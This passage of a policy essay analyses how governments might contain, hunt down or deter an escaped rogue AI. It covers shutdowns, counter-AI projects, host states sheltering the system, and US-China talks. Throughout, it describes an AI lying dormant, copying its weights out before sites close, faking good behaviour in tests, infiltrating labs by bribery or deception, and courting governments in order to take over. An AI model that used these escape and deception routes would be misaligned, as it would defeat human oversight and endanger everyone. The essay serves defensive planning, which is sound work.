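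It could also grow back quickly. In the earlier invented case, where the number of copies doubled every week, a single survivor would become 50,000 copies in less than 16 weeks if it could get enough chips. Governments might then need the public to accept a second shutdown while still recovering from the first.

But containment makes the search easier, because it stops the system from making new copies between searches. In the earlier example with 50 hidden copies, investigators had only an 8 percent chance of finding them all in one search. If they again have a 95 percent chance of finding each remaining copy, a second search raises the chance of finding them all to 88 percent, and a third raises it to more than 99 percent. The real chances would be lower, because investigators who missed a hiding place once would probably miss it again.

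Gruetzemacher suggests starting data centres in a "safe mode" after an incident, so that engineers can check them before normal work resumes. Specialised AI tools might help with these checks, and he thinks they would be more useful at this stage than during containment. The surest method would be to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the affected networks and computers. He doubts that people would accept this unless the AI had already come close to destroying them. A hidden system would probably stay quiet, so keeping the internet off would become harder to justify each week.

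A long shutdown therefore favors a dormant copy of the AI, which loses almost nothing by waiting while the harm to people grows every day. Food reserves and backup systems would let people sustain the shutdown for longer, as a later section describes.

This also weakens the case for one quick and decisive act. A government might cut off the system's power within an hour and then need months of police work in dozens of countries to find what remained. It would need those countries' help even if it had cut off the power without them.

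### Power cuts and strikes on known sites

People may not need a global shutdown if they know where the system is. Vermeer leaves out local measures because he is looking for methods with global reach, but he says they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse wherever people can identify specific targets. For example, authorities could cut the power to a group of data centres. Barnett and colleagues think a shutdown would be relatively straightforward technically if the AI is only in data centres.

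Attacks on data centres can disrupt the services that rely on them, as happened in the Persian Gulf in 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* calls this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones so that the others can take over if one fails. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the strikes disabled two zones at once, which overwhelmed this backup system and caused outages at banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that two days later, Amazon still expected repairs to take a long time.

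So physical attacks on known sites can work, and a company cannot quickly undo them. But Amazon also told its customers to move their work to Europe, the United States or Asia. Some banks and government agencies could not, because the law required them to keep their data in the country. An escaped AI would ignore such laws. If it had a copy and enough chips on another continent, destroying its sites in the Gulf would reduce its computing power but not shut it down.

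Cutting the power may have been a more efficient way to turn off the machines than the drone strikes. Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* reports that after one of the data centres caught fire, local fire crews shut off its power and its generators. With the owner's help, people could do the same to a data centre that was not on fire, though they would have to shut off both the grid supply and the generators. This would also leave the machines intact for investigators and would not be mistaken for an act of war.

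Local action would be enough if the system was still on its developer's machines, or had only just left and was running on a single rented cluster. It could also work against a system at many sites if people knew about all of them, had access to them and closed them at almost the same time. A data centre with a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could send out the *AI 2027* model in a little over three minutes. If teams took a day to close 20 sites, the system could move from the later sites to new ones. If they closed all 20 within a minute, it would not have time to send a complete copy, though it might already have stored copies elsewhere.

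Stored copies would matter less if the system needed a very large number of chips to run. If it could run only in the world's hundred biggest data centres, governments could guard every place where it might restart. If it needed only 32 H100s, it could restart in thousands of ordinary server rooms, and if it could run on personal computers, it could restart almost anywhere.

### How many people would have to agree?

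Most of the shutdown methods that seem fast and unilateral depend on others, even though Vermeer picked them partly because the United States might be able to use them alone. Switching off the root servers requires the cooperation of 12 organisations in four countries. Stopping internet routing requires the cooperation of nearly all the largest networks, and cutting the physical connections takes thousands of workers. A nuclear pulse needs no operator's permission, but it requires other nuclear states to hold their fire.

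Internet operators can refuse a shutdown request. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukrainian officials asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, to withdraw Russia's internet domains. They also wanted the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg shut down. ICANN refused three days later, according to Engadget's *ICANN says it won't kick Russia off the internet*. Its chief executive replied that nobody had the power to shut down the internet. He added that ICANN's role was to keep the internet working, not to stop it, as TechRadar's *ICANN rejects call to remove Russian domains from the Internet* reports.

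ICANN was refusing to take sides in a war, and it might well answer differently if the request came from many governments and concerned a threat to everyone. But its staff would still have to decide whether the request was genuine and whether they had the authority to grant it. If they had never discussed the matter, they might need another three days, and so might each of the other organisations.

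A government could try to force the companies on its own territory to comply. If the US government had the legal power, it might give orders to nine of the 12 root-server operators within hours. It would still need skilled staff to carry out the orders, and it would have no such power over the operators in Stockholm or Tokyo. Gruetzemacher concludes that no single country could manage a widely distributed AI without either getting other countries to cooperate or violating their sovereignty.

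This does not rule out every unilateral act. Vermeer studied only a few methods, and he set aside air strikes on power stations and data centres because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. Acting alone works best when the system has spread least. If the whole system were in one data centre in a weak country, for example, a powerful state could destroy the building and accept the consequences.

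For a system that has spread further, Vermeer thinks planning before a crisis would give governments better options, such as coordinated local and national measures instead of a single global one. If everyone consented beforehand, the shutdown itself could take minutes.

Prior agreement does not make a weak shutdown method effective. Even if all 12 root-server operators had signed an agreement years earlier and switched off their servers in the same minute, a capable AI could still connect to other machines using numerical addresses it had saved. Prior agreement helps much more with simultaneous power cuts, because each country that joins leaves the system fewer places to run. If 30 countries could each disconnect their large data centres within a minute of a shared signal, the system would have to restart on smaller machines or in a country that had stayed out.

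## Could states build a counter-AI after an escape?

Even with the internet off, people might have to search thousands of server rooms and millions of home computers for copies of a system smarter than they are. They might want a counter-AI, an AI system that finds, obstructs or removes the rogue one. Bengio (2023) argued in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that it is logical to meet an enemy smarter than humans with help that is also smarter than humans. If states started building a counter-AI only after the escape, they would have to finish within the contestable period. Whether they could do so would depend heavily on how ambitious a tool they wanted.

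### Programs that starve or hunt a rogue AI

Vermeer considers two tools, both of them narrow AI models with little or no freedom to set their own course.

"Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and waste their processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. Vermeer compares them to an invasive pest in an ecosystem. They would work much like the programs criminals already spread to secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. They would have to break into new machines and rewrite themselves when the rogue AI blocked them. Ideally, they would also stop on command once the crisis was over.

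Vermeer doubts that the vermin could keep up with a powerful rogue AI, which might adapt faster and delete them. The stop command is another weakness, because the rogue AI could discover and use it. Even successful vermin might not achieve much. Suppose they took 90 percent of the processing power from every copy of Agent-4, the AI in *AI 2027* that thinks about 50 times faster than people. Each copy would still think about five times faster than people, and any hospital or bank with infected machines would also lose computing power.

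A "hunter/killer AI" would spread from system to system and delete any copies of the rogue AI it found. It would have to be good enough at hacking to get into those systems, capable enough to beat an opponent that adapts, and still under human control. Vermeer suspects that nobody could build one that is both capable enough and controlled, since the restrictions that keep it safe may also make it lose. Its main advantage would be hardware, because people could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered devices.

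He thinks such tools are more likely to work than nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. The nearest precedent, though a crude one, is Welchia, a program released in August 2003. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It also overloaded networks with its traffic, even though Blaster did nothing to resist removal.

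Gruetzemacher would save both tools for neutralization, because they don't immediately cut off anything the rogue AI needs to survive. A hunter that took three weeks to work through a country's computers would give the copies three weeks to move. If people had already stopped the copies from spreading, the delay would matter much less. In the earlier example, investigators had only an 8 percent chance of finding all 50 hidden copies in one search. If a hunter raised the chance of finding each copy from 95 to 99 percent, they would have a 61 percent chance of finding them all.

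The hunter's job would also be easier after containment. With the networks off, engineers would have to carry it from site to site and run it on machines they had already isolated, so it would need little skill at breaking in and no ability to copy itself. Gruetzemacher expects an effective hunter would have to be as unconstrained as its target. That seems right if the hunter has to fight running copies, but less so if it only inspects machines that people have switched off and restarted safely.

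### How long would a joint project take?

The table gives rough durations for a few close allies to adapt an existing model and for a wide coalition to train a new one.

| Step | Allies adapt a model | Coalition trains a model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on membership and command | 30 days | 7 months or more | The earlier invented case; atomic talks in 1943 |
| Pool chips and staff | 1 week | 4 months | Reassigning existing chips; building a large new site |
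| Secure the site | 2 months | 6 months | OpenAI's new safeguards in 2026; a guess |
| Prepare the model | 1 month | 4 months | A guess; the calculation below |
| Test that it is safe | 1 month | 6 months | A guess; OpenAI's work on GPT-4 |
| Deploy it | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | A guess; an FBI operation in 2021 |

States building a counter-AI together would have to agree on who takes part and who commands. In January 1943 the United States cut back the atomic research it shared with Britain, and the two governments did not settle the terms of their cooperation until August, even though they were wartime allies. Rivals would probably need longer. In December 2026 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service was still asking for AI crisis hotlines with China (Lin 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*).

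AI companies could reassign their own chips within days, but governments are less well prepared. Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that the United States has little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence tasks, partly because it lacks the computing infrastructure and buys too slowly. If the coalition needed a new site, a good comparison would be xAI's Colossus, which the company said it built in 122 days in 2024 with 100,000 GPUs.

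OpenAI took about two months after the July 2026 attack to put new safeguards in place, and a research model soon found a gap in them. A site for building a counter-AI would need much better protection to keep out a superintelligence.

**The model.** Adapting an existing model might take weeks. A new one takes longer, even with a lot of hardware. At the earlier rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, a training run of 10²⁷ operations on 100,000 of them would take

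**10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days**

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. GPT-4 was a chatbot, and nobody planned to let it act freely on other people's computers.

**Deployment.** In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting flaws in its email servers. Six weeks later the FBI announced that, with a court's permission, it had deleted the hackers' programs from hundreds of American machines. States would need similar permission in many countries to deploy a counter-AI.

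The allies would need 171 days to carry out these steps one after another. They could cut this to 134 days by gathering chips, securing the site and adapting the model at the same time, but they would then be working on the model before the site was secure. If they took 60 days to notice the escape, they would finish on day 194 even on the faster schedule, about 11 days too late for a six-month contestable period. The coalition would need a little over two years even if it built and secured its site at the same time, so it would finish in time only if the contestable period lasted for years.

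### The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed

Supporters of an emergency project can point out that governments have sometimes worked much faster than usual. Generous and colleagues report that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Yet the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people, tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, less than three years after the US Army took it over. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, started in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine that December.

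The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed both saved time by funding several approaches before anyone knew which would work. The Manhattan Project built plants for different ways of making bomb material, and Warp Speed paid companies to manufacture vaccines still in trials. States could fund several counter-AIs in the same way.

But Warp Speed also shows that testing and authorisation are hard to shorten. Moderna settled its vaccine's design within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but these steps took the next eleven months. Moderna could choose a design so quickly because researchers had spent years studying related viruses and knew which protein to target, whereas nobody has comparable experience with rogue superintelligences.

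Testing a counter-AI would also be harder than testing a vaccine or a bomb, because a misaligned one might behave well during tests to win approval. The project couldn't test the counter-AI against the rogue AI without revealing it, either. And while the physics stayed the same as the Manhattan Project worked on it, a rogue AI would be trying to find out what the project was building and prepare for it.

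### Solving alignment in a hurry

The rogue AI would exist because its developer had failed to align it, probably with more time and less pressure than states would have when building a counter-AI in an emergency. Bengio wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to build AI systems that were guaranteed not to become misaligned. If the states also failed to align their AI, there would be two rogue superintelligences.

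Hand-written rules would probably not solve this. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) quotes an unnamed AI executive who compares the task to keeping a teenager at home at night. Parents can forbid leaving through the doors, the garage or the windows, but they wouldn't think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall.

The most practical response is to use models that people already have some reason to trust, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack. The UK Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilot projects using advanced AI helped identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Fixing such vulnerabilities would close some of the rogue AI's routes into other computers, and people could check much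 of the work themselves.

Existing models have a track record, but only in situations where they had little chance of seizing power. They might also be too weak. A model that can find a thousand software flaws may still miss the one that a superintelligence uses. If the rogue AI came from the same developer, the trusted model might share the training fault that caused the problem.

Another reply is to build a system that predicts but doesn't act. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio leads as scientific director, describes one in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Its "Scientist AI" estimates how likely statements are to be true. Training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers on the world, so it should have no incentive to manipulate anyone. LawZero offers a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce hidden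 goals.

Such a predictor could estimate whether a company was a front for the rogue AI, or whether a program was one of its copies, and people could then decide what to do. But LawZero's argument doesn't cover more capable agents built on top of the predictor, such as a hunter/killer AI. The safest kind of counter-AI is therefore better suited to investigating the rogue AI than to fighting it.

### Keeping the rogue AI out

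The Manhattan Project had extensive security, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union and did not confess until 1950. A superintelligence could also bribe or deceive the staff of a counter-AI project. The project would use AI to write much of its code, and if the rogue AI had tampered with that model, it could plant flaws in the counter-AI before the project had finished securing its site.

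Bengio wants researchers to keep defensive methods confidential, because a rogue AI could read anything they post online and plan around it. Generous and colleagues similarly warn that AI systems learn about people's countermeasures from their training data. They recommend dedicated teams with resources already in place.

Dividing the work among several separate laboratories would make it harder for the rogue AI to compromise the whole effort. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of infiltrating each of three laboratories, independently of the others. It then has less than a 3 percent chance of infiltrating all three, but a 66 percent chance of infiltrating at least one. The separation would help only if the laboratories checked what they received from one another, including code and models. Otherwise, one infiltrated laboratory could compromise the rest.

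### Who would control it?

A program that can enter any computer and delete its contents would also be an effective weapon against other states. Bengio (2024), in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, asks who would control such powerful AI and to what ends. Members of a joint project would ask the same about the counter-AI, and the secrecy that kept the rogue AI out would make it harder to reassure them.

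A narrower tool would be less frightening. A hunter that could recognise only the exact file containing the rogue AI's weights would be almost useless for attacking a government, but the rogue AI could defeat it by slightly changing the numbers in the file. The hunter would need more judgement to recognise altered copies, and its owners could then more easily turn it on something else.

Members could instead demand a veto over each use of the counter-AI. But the rogue AI might need only minutes to copy itself elsewhere, so even an hour's discussion might let it escape again. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) proposes a compromise for AI attacks in general. Governments would authorise defensive agents in advance to take limited steps, such as blocking connections and cancelling login details, but agents would need separate government authorisation to enter another country's systems.

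This arrangement would protect members from one another fairly well. It would also slow the counter-AI at every border unless governments had given permission beforehand. Baldoni wants the United States and its European allies to agree on compatible rules for deploying such agents, but a counter-AI might also need access to computers in China.

### Catching up with a system that keeps improving

The rogue AI would keep improving during the 134 days the allies needed. If its abilities doubled every three months, it would be almost three times as capable when the allies deployed the counter-AI as when they began work on it.

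But people would have far more chips. Suppose they controlled 99 percent of the world's AI computing power and the rogue AI had the rest. If the rogue AI tripled what it got out of its chips each year while people's software stayed the same, it would need a little over four years to catch up. If people could spare only a tenth of their chips for the project, it would need about two. A superintelligence might improve faster, and computing power might not translate so directly into ability. Vermeer's hope that a hunter could win with more hardware also assumes that more computing power brings more ability.

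The rogue AI may also struggle to align a successor with its own goals. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a model that considers designing a successor too risky, because the successor might not share its goals, and so flees its developer. This is encouraging for systems near human level, but a superintelligence might already have solved the problem, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

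*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that the first rogue AIs may be weaker than humanity or about as strong. A model that expects its developer to replace it within months might attempt a takeover with a low chance of success, because waiting would mean certain defeat. Existing models might be good enough to help against such an AI. They are much less reassuring if the system is already superintelligent when it escapes.

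Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that more hardware would be enough. In a passage from his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that Max Ra quotes, he argues that out-of-control AIs have advantages that good ones lack. They can steal resources, manipulate people with lies, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They also don't have to coordinate different groups of people. A counter-AI that respected the law would have to ask permission while its opponent was breaking in, and one that protected people would have to prevent many kinds of attack. With a 99.9 percent chance of protecting each of 1,000 vital sites, it would have only a 37 percent chance of protecting them all.

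Governments can take over data centres openly and legally, while a rogue AI has to rent or steal computing power without attracting attention. If governments can use those powers quickly, they are at less of a disadvantage than Byrnes's list suggests.

### Laboratories ready before an escape

In a 2023 essay, Bengio calls for governments to prepare a "Plan B" in case regulation fails. He proposes a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, dedicated solely to defending humanity against rogue AIs. Governments would provide most of the money, but the laboratories would stay independent of them and could not use their AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work, set safety standards and possibly pool computing power.

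The network is partly meant to address the fear of domination. If one member country became a dictatorship, the others would have AI of comparable power. Similarly, if one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, that AI would face several good AIs that were at least as capable. This protection against a rogue AI depends on the other AIs being well aligned. If the laboratories had all used the same flawed alignment method, the network could produce several rogue AIs.

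Bengio proposes that the laboratories share safety methods with countries outside the network, including non-democratic ones, but keep the most sensitive research inside it. Keeping that research secret might protect it but make it harder to get China's help with an escaped system. The laboratories' independence could also be difficult to maintain, because a government that had paid for the most powerful AI in the world would be tempted to use it for something else.

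Bengio's later work takes up parts of the plan. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a single nonprofit rather than an international network (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero expects Scientist AI to serve mainly as a guardrail on other AIs and a research tool. Bengio also contributed to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan for countries to develop advanced AI together. Countries that had already done this would have much of the staff, hardware and shared rules that an emergency project would need. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) argues more broadly that countries should manage transformative AI as a global public good.

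Companies and governments have begun building more modest defences. Bomey and Sabin report that Nvidia worked with more than 100 companies on an open-source platform that can monitor AI agents and potentially quarantine them, but that some security teams are struggling to choose among such products. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said that British security agencies were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

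These efforts would help with investigation and repairs, but they are far smaller than Bengio's network. It would be hard to persuade governments to pay for laboratories that might wait years for an escape. Generous and colleagues point out that governments have long been reluctant to spend scarce money on protection against threats that may never appear.

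## What if a state shelters or sides with the system?

If one government refused to take part in an embargo, a coordinated power cut or a hunter program, the system would still have somewhere to run. A host state could supply electricity, chips and technicians. It could also offer legal protection, diplomats and an army, which an escaped AI would find hard to get by itself. If that army had nuclear weapons, other states might not dare to attack the system, however few copies it had.

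### Why a government might host it

Some governments would want what the system can do. It could design weapons, break into rivals' networks and make sense of what it found there. It could also earn or steal money, which would appeal most to a state under sanctions. North Korea has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that an AI on the loose could do the same on a larger scale. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.)

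Other governments might shelter the system out of fear. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. They are writing about the race to build superintelligence, but a government that thought its neighbour was about to take in an escaped system could reason the same way and decide to take it in first.

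A government might also not believe the system is dangerous. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a reckless leader who might see a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. They think the real odds are far worse, but a leader will act on his own estimate.

Some countries might shelter the system without their governments ever deciding to. A minister could approve a data centre for what looks like a foreign software company. A security chief could be taking the system's money or be afraid of what it had recorded through a hacked camera.

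Even a selfish government has good reasons to refuse to shelter or side with the system. A system that ran in a country's data centres and advised its generals would be well placed to take over that country before any other. Dictators tend to be suspicious of anyone who becomes too useful, and an AI that nobody can arrest should worry them more than an ambitious general. But they would refuse for these reasons only if they saw the system as a potential rival, and it would try to look like a tool.

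### Alliance, tolerance and failure to search

Governments already give cybercriminals safe havens, in three quite different ways.

| Type of haven | What the government knows | Cybercrime example | What might change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing alliance | It knows what it is hosting and works with it | North Korean hackers who steal for the state | A better offer or a credible threat |
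| Tolerance | It has a good idea but does not interfere | Ransomware gangs in Russia | Pressure tied to something else it wants |
| Failure to search | It does not know, or cannot police the area | Scam compounds on Myanmar's borders | Investigators, equipment and money |

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. Several gangs in Russia have long followed an unwritten rule against attacking Russian targets, and some of their programs stop if the computer's language is set to Russian. After one gang's attack shut down a major American fuel pipeline in May 2021, President Biden pressed President Putin to act. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another gang, REvil, at Washington's request. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation soon ended. Russia could evidently have acted earlier, and its willingness depended on its wider relationship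 with the United States.

Scam compounds in Myanmar show how a haven can survive a supply cut. In February 2025 Thailand stopped supplying electricity, fuel and internet service to several border towns where criminal groups ran the compounds. Thousands of people got out over the following weeks, but many compounds kept working with diesel generators and satellite internet.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell the three types of haven apart, because an ally of the system would also claim that it had searched and found nothing. If other countries punished a government that only lacked investigators, they could push it towards the system. But if they sent investigators to help a government secretly allied with the system, the system would learn how they searched.

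### Why one refusal makes the next one harder

A country that hosted the system would get the benefits while exposing every country to the danger. If a country of 10 million people took the system in and the system later killed everyone, more than 99.8 percent of the deaths would occur in other countries. A government that counts only harm to its own citizens would therefore ignore nearly all of the harm when deciding whether to host the system.

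The reward for hosting the system also grows as more countries refuse, so the temptation to break an embargo is greatest when almost every country has joined it. If 50 countries would sell the system computing power, none of them could ask for much, but a single willing seller could ask for almost anything the system could provide.

Once one country has given in, others have less reason to hold out. The system already has a home, so refusing mainly denies them a share in the benefits. Some may also start to think that the system will win and that its early supporters will do better than its opponents. A small state may see little point in holding out alone against a system that is already loose. An agreement not to build superintelligence does not have this problem in the same form, because every state that holds back helps to keep one from being built.

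### How likely is it that every state refuses?

If each of *n* states has the same chance *p* of sheltering the system, independently of the others, then:

**chance that all of them refuse = (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If each of 190 states has an independent 1 percent chance of sheltering or siding with the system, the chance that all of them refuse is only about 15 percent. If only ten states have enough chips to matter, that chance rises to about 90 percent. To reach 90 percent with 190 states, diplomats would have to reduce each state's chance of sheltering or siding with the system from 1 percent to about one in 1,800.

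The number of countries that would have to refuse the system shelter depends on what it needs. One copy of the *AI 2027* model would fit on 32 H100s, which most countries could house, so leaving it no refuge at all would require closer to 190 countries to refuse. To run thousands of copies or train a successor, the system would need one of the few countries with large data centres. Governments that could not do everything would probably do best to concentrate on those countries and accept that a copy might survive elsewhere.

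They should also concentrate on whichever of the ten states is most likely to give in. Suppose one has a 20 percent chance of giving in and the other nine have 1 percent each. There is then a 73 percent chance that all ten refuse. Halving the risk in the weakest state would raise this to 82 percent, while eliminating the risk in the other nine would raise it only to 80 percent.

These calculations assume that the 1 percent chance covers the whole contestable period. If it were 1 percent per year and the period lasted five years, the chance that all ten states would hold firm would be only about 60 percent.

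The assumption of independence is unrealistic, since the same system would be approaching every government. An offer or a forged document that worked in one capital would probably work in others. Suppose the system has a 10 percent chance of finding such a method. If it finds one, each state has a 10 percent chance of giving in, and otherwise no state does. Each state's overall chance of giving in is still 1 percent, but the chance that all 190 refuse rises from 15 percent to about 90 percent. In the other 10 percent of cases, an average of 19 states give in together, and a coalition that could handle one defector might be unable to handle 19.

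The system could also choose which governments to approach. It would look for the one with the most to gain, or the one whose officials were easiest to fool, so the risk in the most willing state matters more than the average risk across all states.

### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

Small groups of outsiders have conquered large states by joining local conflicts. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought him at first and then joined him, and tens of thousands of indigenous allies helped him besiege and capture the Aztec capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother, and several peoples under Inca rule sided with the Spanish.

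The allies had sensible reasons for siding with the Spanish. The Tlaxcalans wanted to be rid of an enemy they knew well, and for generations they kept privileges under Spanish rule that other peoples did not get. But they lost their independence along with everyone else. Manco Inca, whom Pizarro put on the throne as a puppet, rebelled in 1536 and nearly retook Cusco, but by then the Spanish had a secure foothold. A government that hosted an escaped AI might likewise change its mind too late.

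The comparison with Cortés is imperfect. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital before the siege and killed a large part of its population, including the emperor, but an AI would have to create such an epidemic deliberately. Cortés received men and supplies from overseas, whereas an escaped system has no home country to send it reinforcements or supplies. The Tlaxcalans could not have known what the Spanish had already done in the Caribbean, while every modern government can read about Cortés. A host state would also control the AI's electricity, at least at the beginning. On the other hand, Cortés could not copy himself, and he was no more intelligent than the people he negotiated with.

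We also remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survivors reached Mexico, eight years later. The conquests are good evidence that outsiders can win this way when local people are divided, but we can't infer from them how often such attempts succeed.

### Inducements, sanctions, sabotage and force

The mildest remedy is for other countries to outbid the system by offering a potential host money, a defence guarantee or access to AI that those countries control. This suits governments that want security or income, and it can be quick. However, a superintelligence might be able to offer more, a host could accept the countries' offer and keep the system anyway, and other governments might hint that they might host it too in order to get a similar offer.

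Sanctions harm the coalition less than war would, and they can start small. But they take months to hurt the host state, and they make it more dependent on the system, the one partner that still helps it. They would work best on a government that merely tolerated the system and had a lot of foreign trade to lose.

Sabotage is faster. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways to disable an AI project that would also work on a host's data centres, such as extorting insiders or launching cyberattacks on the cooling systems and nearby power plants. But the superintelligence could defend the host's networks. The attackers would also have to hit every site, because a host that survived the attack would have more reason to let the system defend it.

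Yudkowsky and Soares support military force as a last resort against a state determined to build superintelligence. They imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain warning such a state that all six would treat the attempt as a threat to their own lives. They think even a leader who disagreed about the danger would probably not want to defy that coalition. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for limited force.

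The threat would be credible against a small country but much less credible against one of the six. The United States and China would be among the most useful hosts because they have so many chips. Concentrating effort on the states that matter most means relying mainly on persuasion, because they are the hardest to threaten. A strike on a nuclear-armed host could start a war that killed millions and left the system's copies in other countries untouched.

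### Deterrence with no project left to deter

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether that state kept control of its AI or lost it. They would begin with spying and covert sabotage and, if these failed, escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally to wider hostilities. The expectation of this response should deter every state from making such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already roughly the situation between the leading powers, without any treaty.

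The scheme needs a project in a known place, run by a government that would rather stop the project than lose it. No such government runs an escaped system. The state whose company built it can no longer stop it, so sabotaging that state's laboratories would achieve little. Sabotage could even do harm, because a government that expected it after an accident would have a reason to keep the accident secret.

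The threat could move from the builder to the host. Other states would announce that they would disable the data centres of any country that sheltered the system. A government that cared only about its own costs and benefits would refuse to host if

**chance of being caught and attacked × damage from the attack > value of hosting**

If hosting were worth $200 billion to a government and an attack would cost it $500 billion, the threat would work only if the government put the chance of an attack above 40 percent. That requires good detection, which is easier under MAIM than in a hunt for an escaped system, because a site for training superintelligence is enormous, while a host could hide 32 H100s in the basement of a ministry. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting a training site deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal data centre.

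Threats also work less well after a state has taken the system in. Stopping a government from acting is easier than making it publicly reverse a decision, and by then the system may be advising it on how to respond. A government that does not know it is hosting the system cannot comply. Hendrycks and colleagues say their scheme requires rational actors, and a state whose officials had come under the system's influence might no longer act rationally.

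People could try to deter the AI itself by threatening to destroy it, but if they could destroy it, they probably would anyway, so the AI would gain little by behaving well. The AI might be better able to deter people if it had a biological weapon or a nuclear-armed host. Hendrycks and colleagues are themselves pessimistic about this stage, writing that if one powerful system gets loose, "there may be no wrestling back control".

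Two of the scheme's recommendations would still help a coalition that had to disable data centres in a country that was not its enemy. The first is that rivals explain their escalation steps to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. The second is that states build joint off-switches.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries whose refusal to host the system would matter most, have started to talk about AI. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York and left chip export controls out of it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). After the leaders' summit later that week, both governments announced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI.

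The published text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has only three sentences on AI. In them, the two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", schedule the next exchange for November and agree to establish the channel. The White House version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the whole technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

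By mid-November the governments were still developing the channel. *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. As described, it might not cover an escaped AI from a third country or of unknown origin. Bessent had said in a November 10 speech that the dialogue would also address how to assess advanced models before companies release them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

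Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

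The announcements leave out nearly everything the two governments would need in order to respond to an escaped system together:

- what counts as an incident, and how quickly a government must report one
- what evidence each side would share, and whether its investigators could visit the other's data centres
- whether either would shut down computers at the other's request
- any promise not to shelter or use an escaped AI

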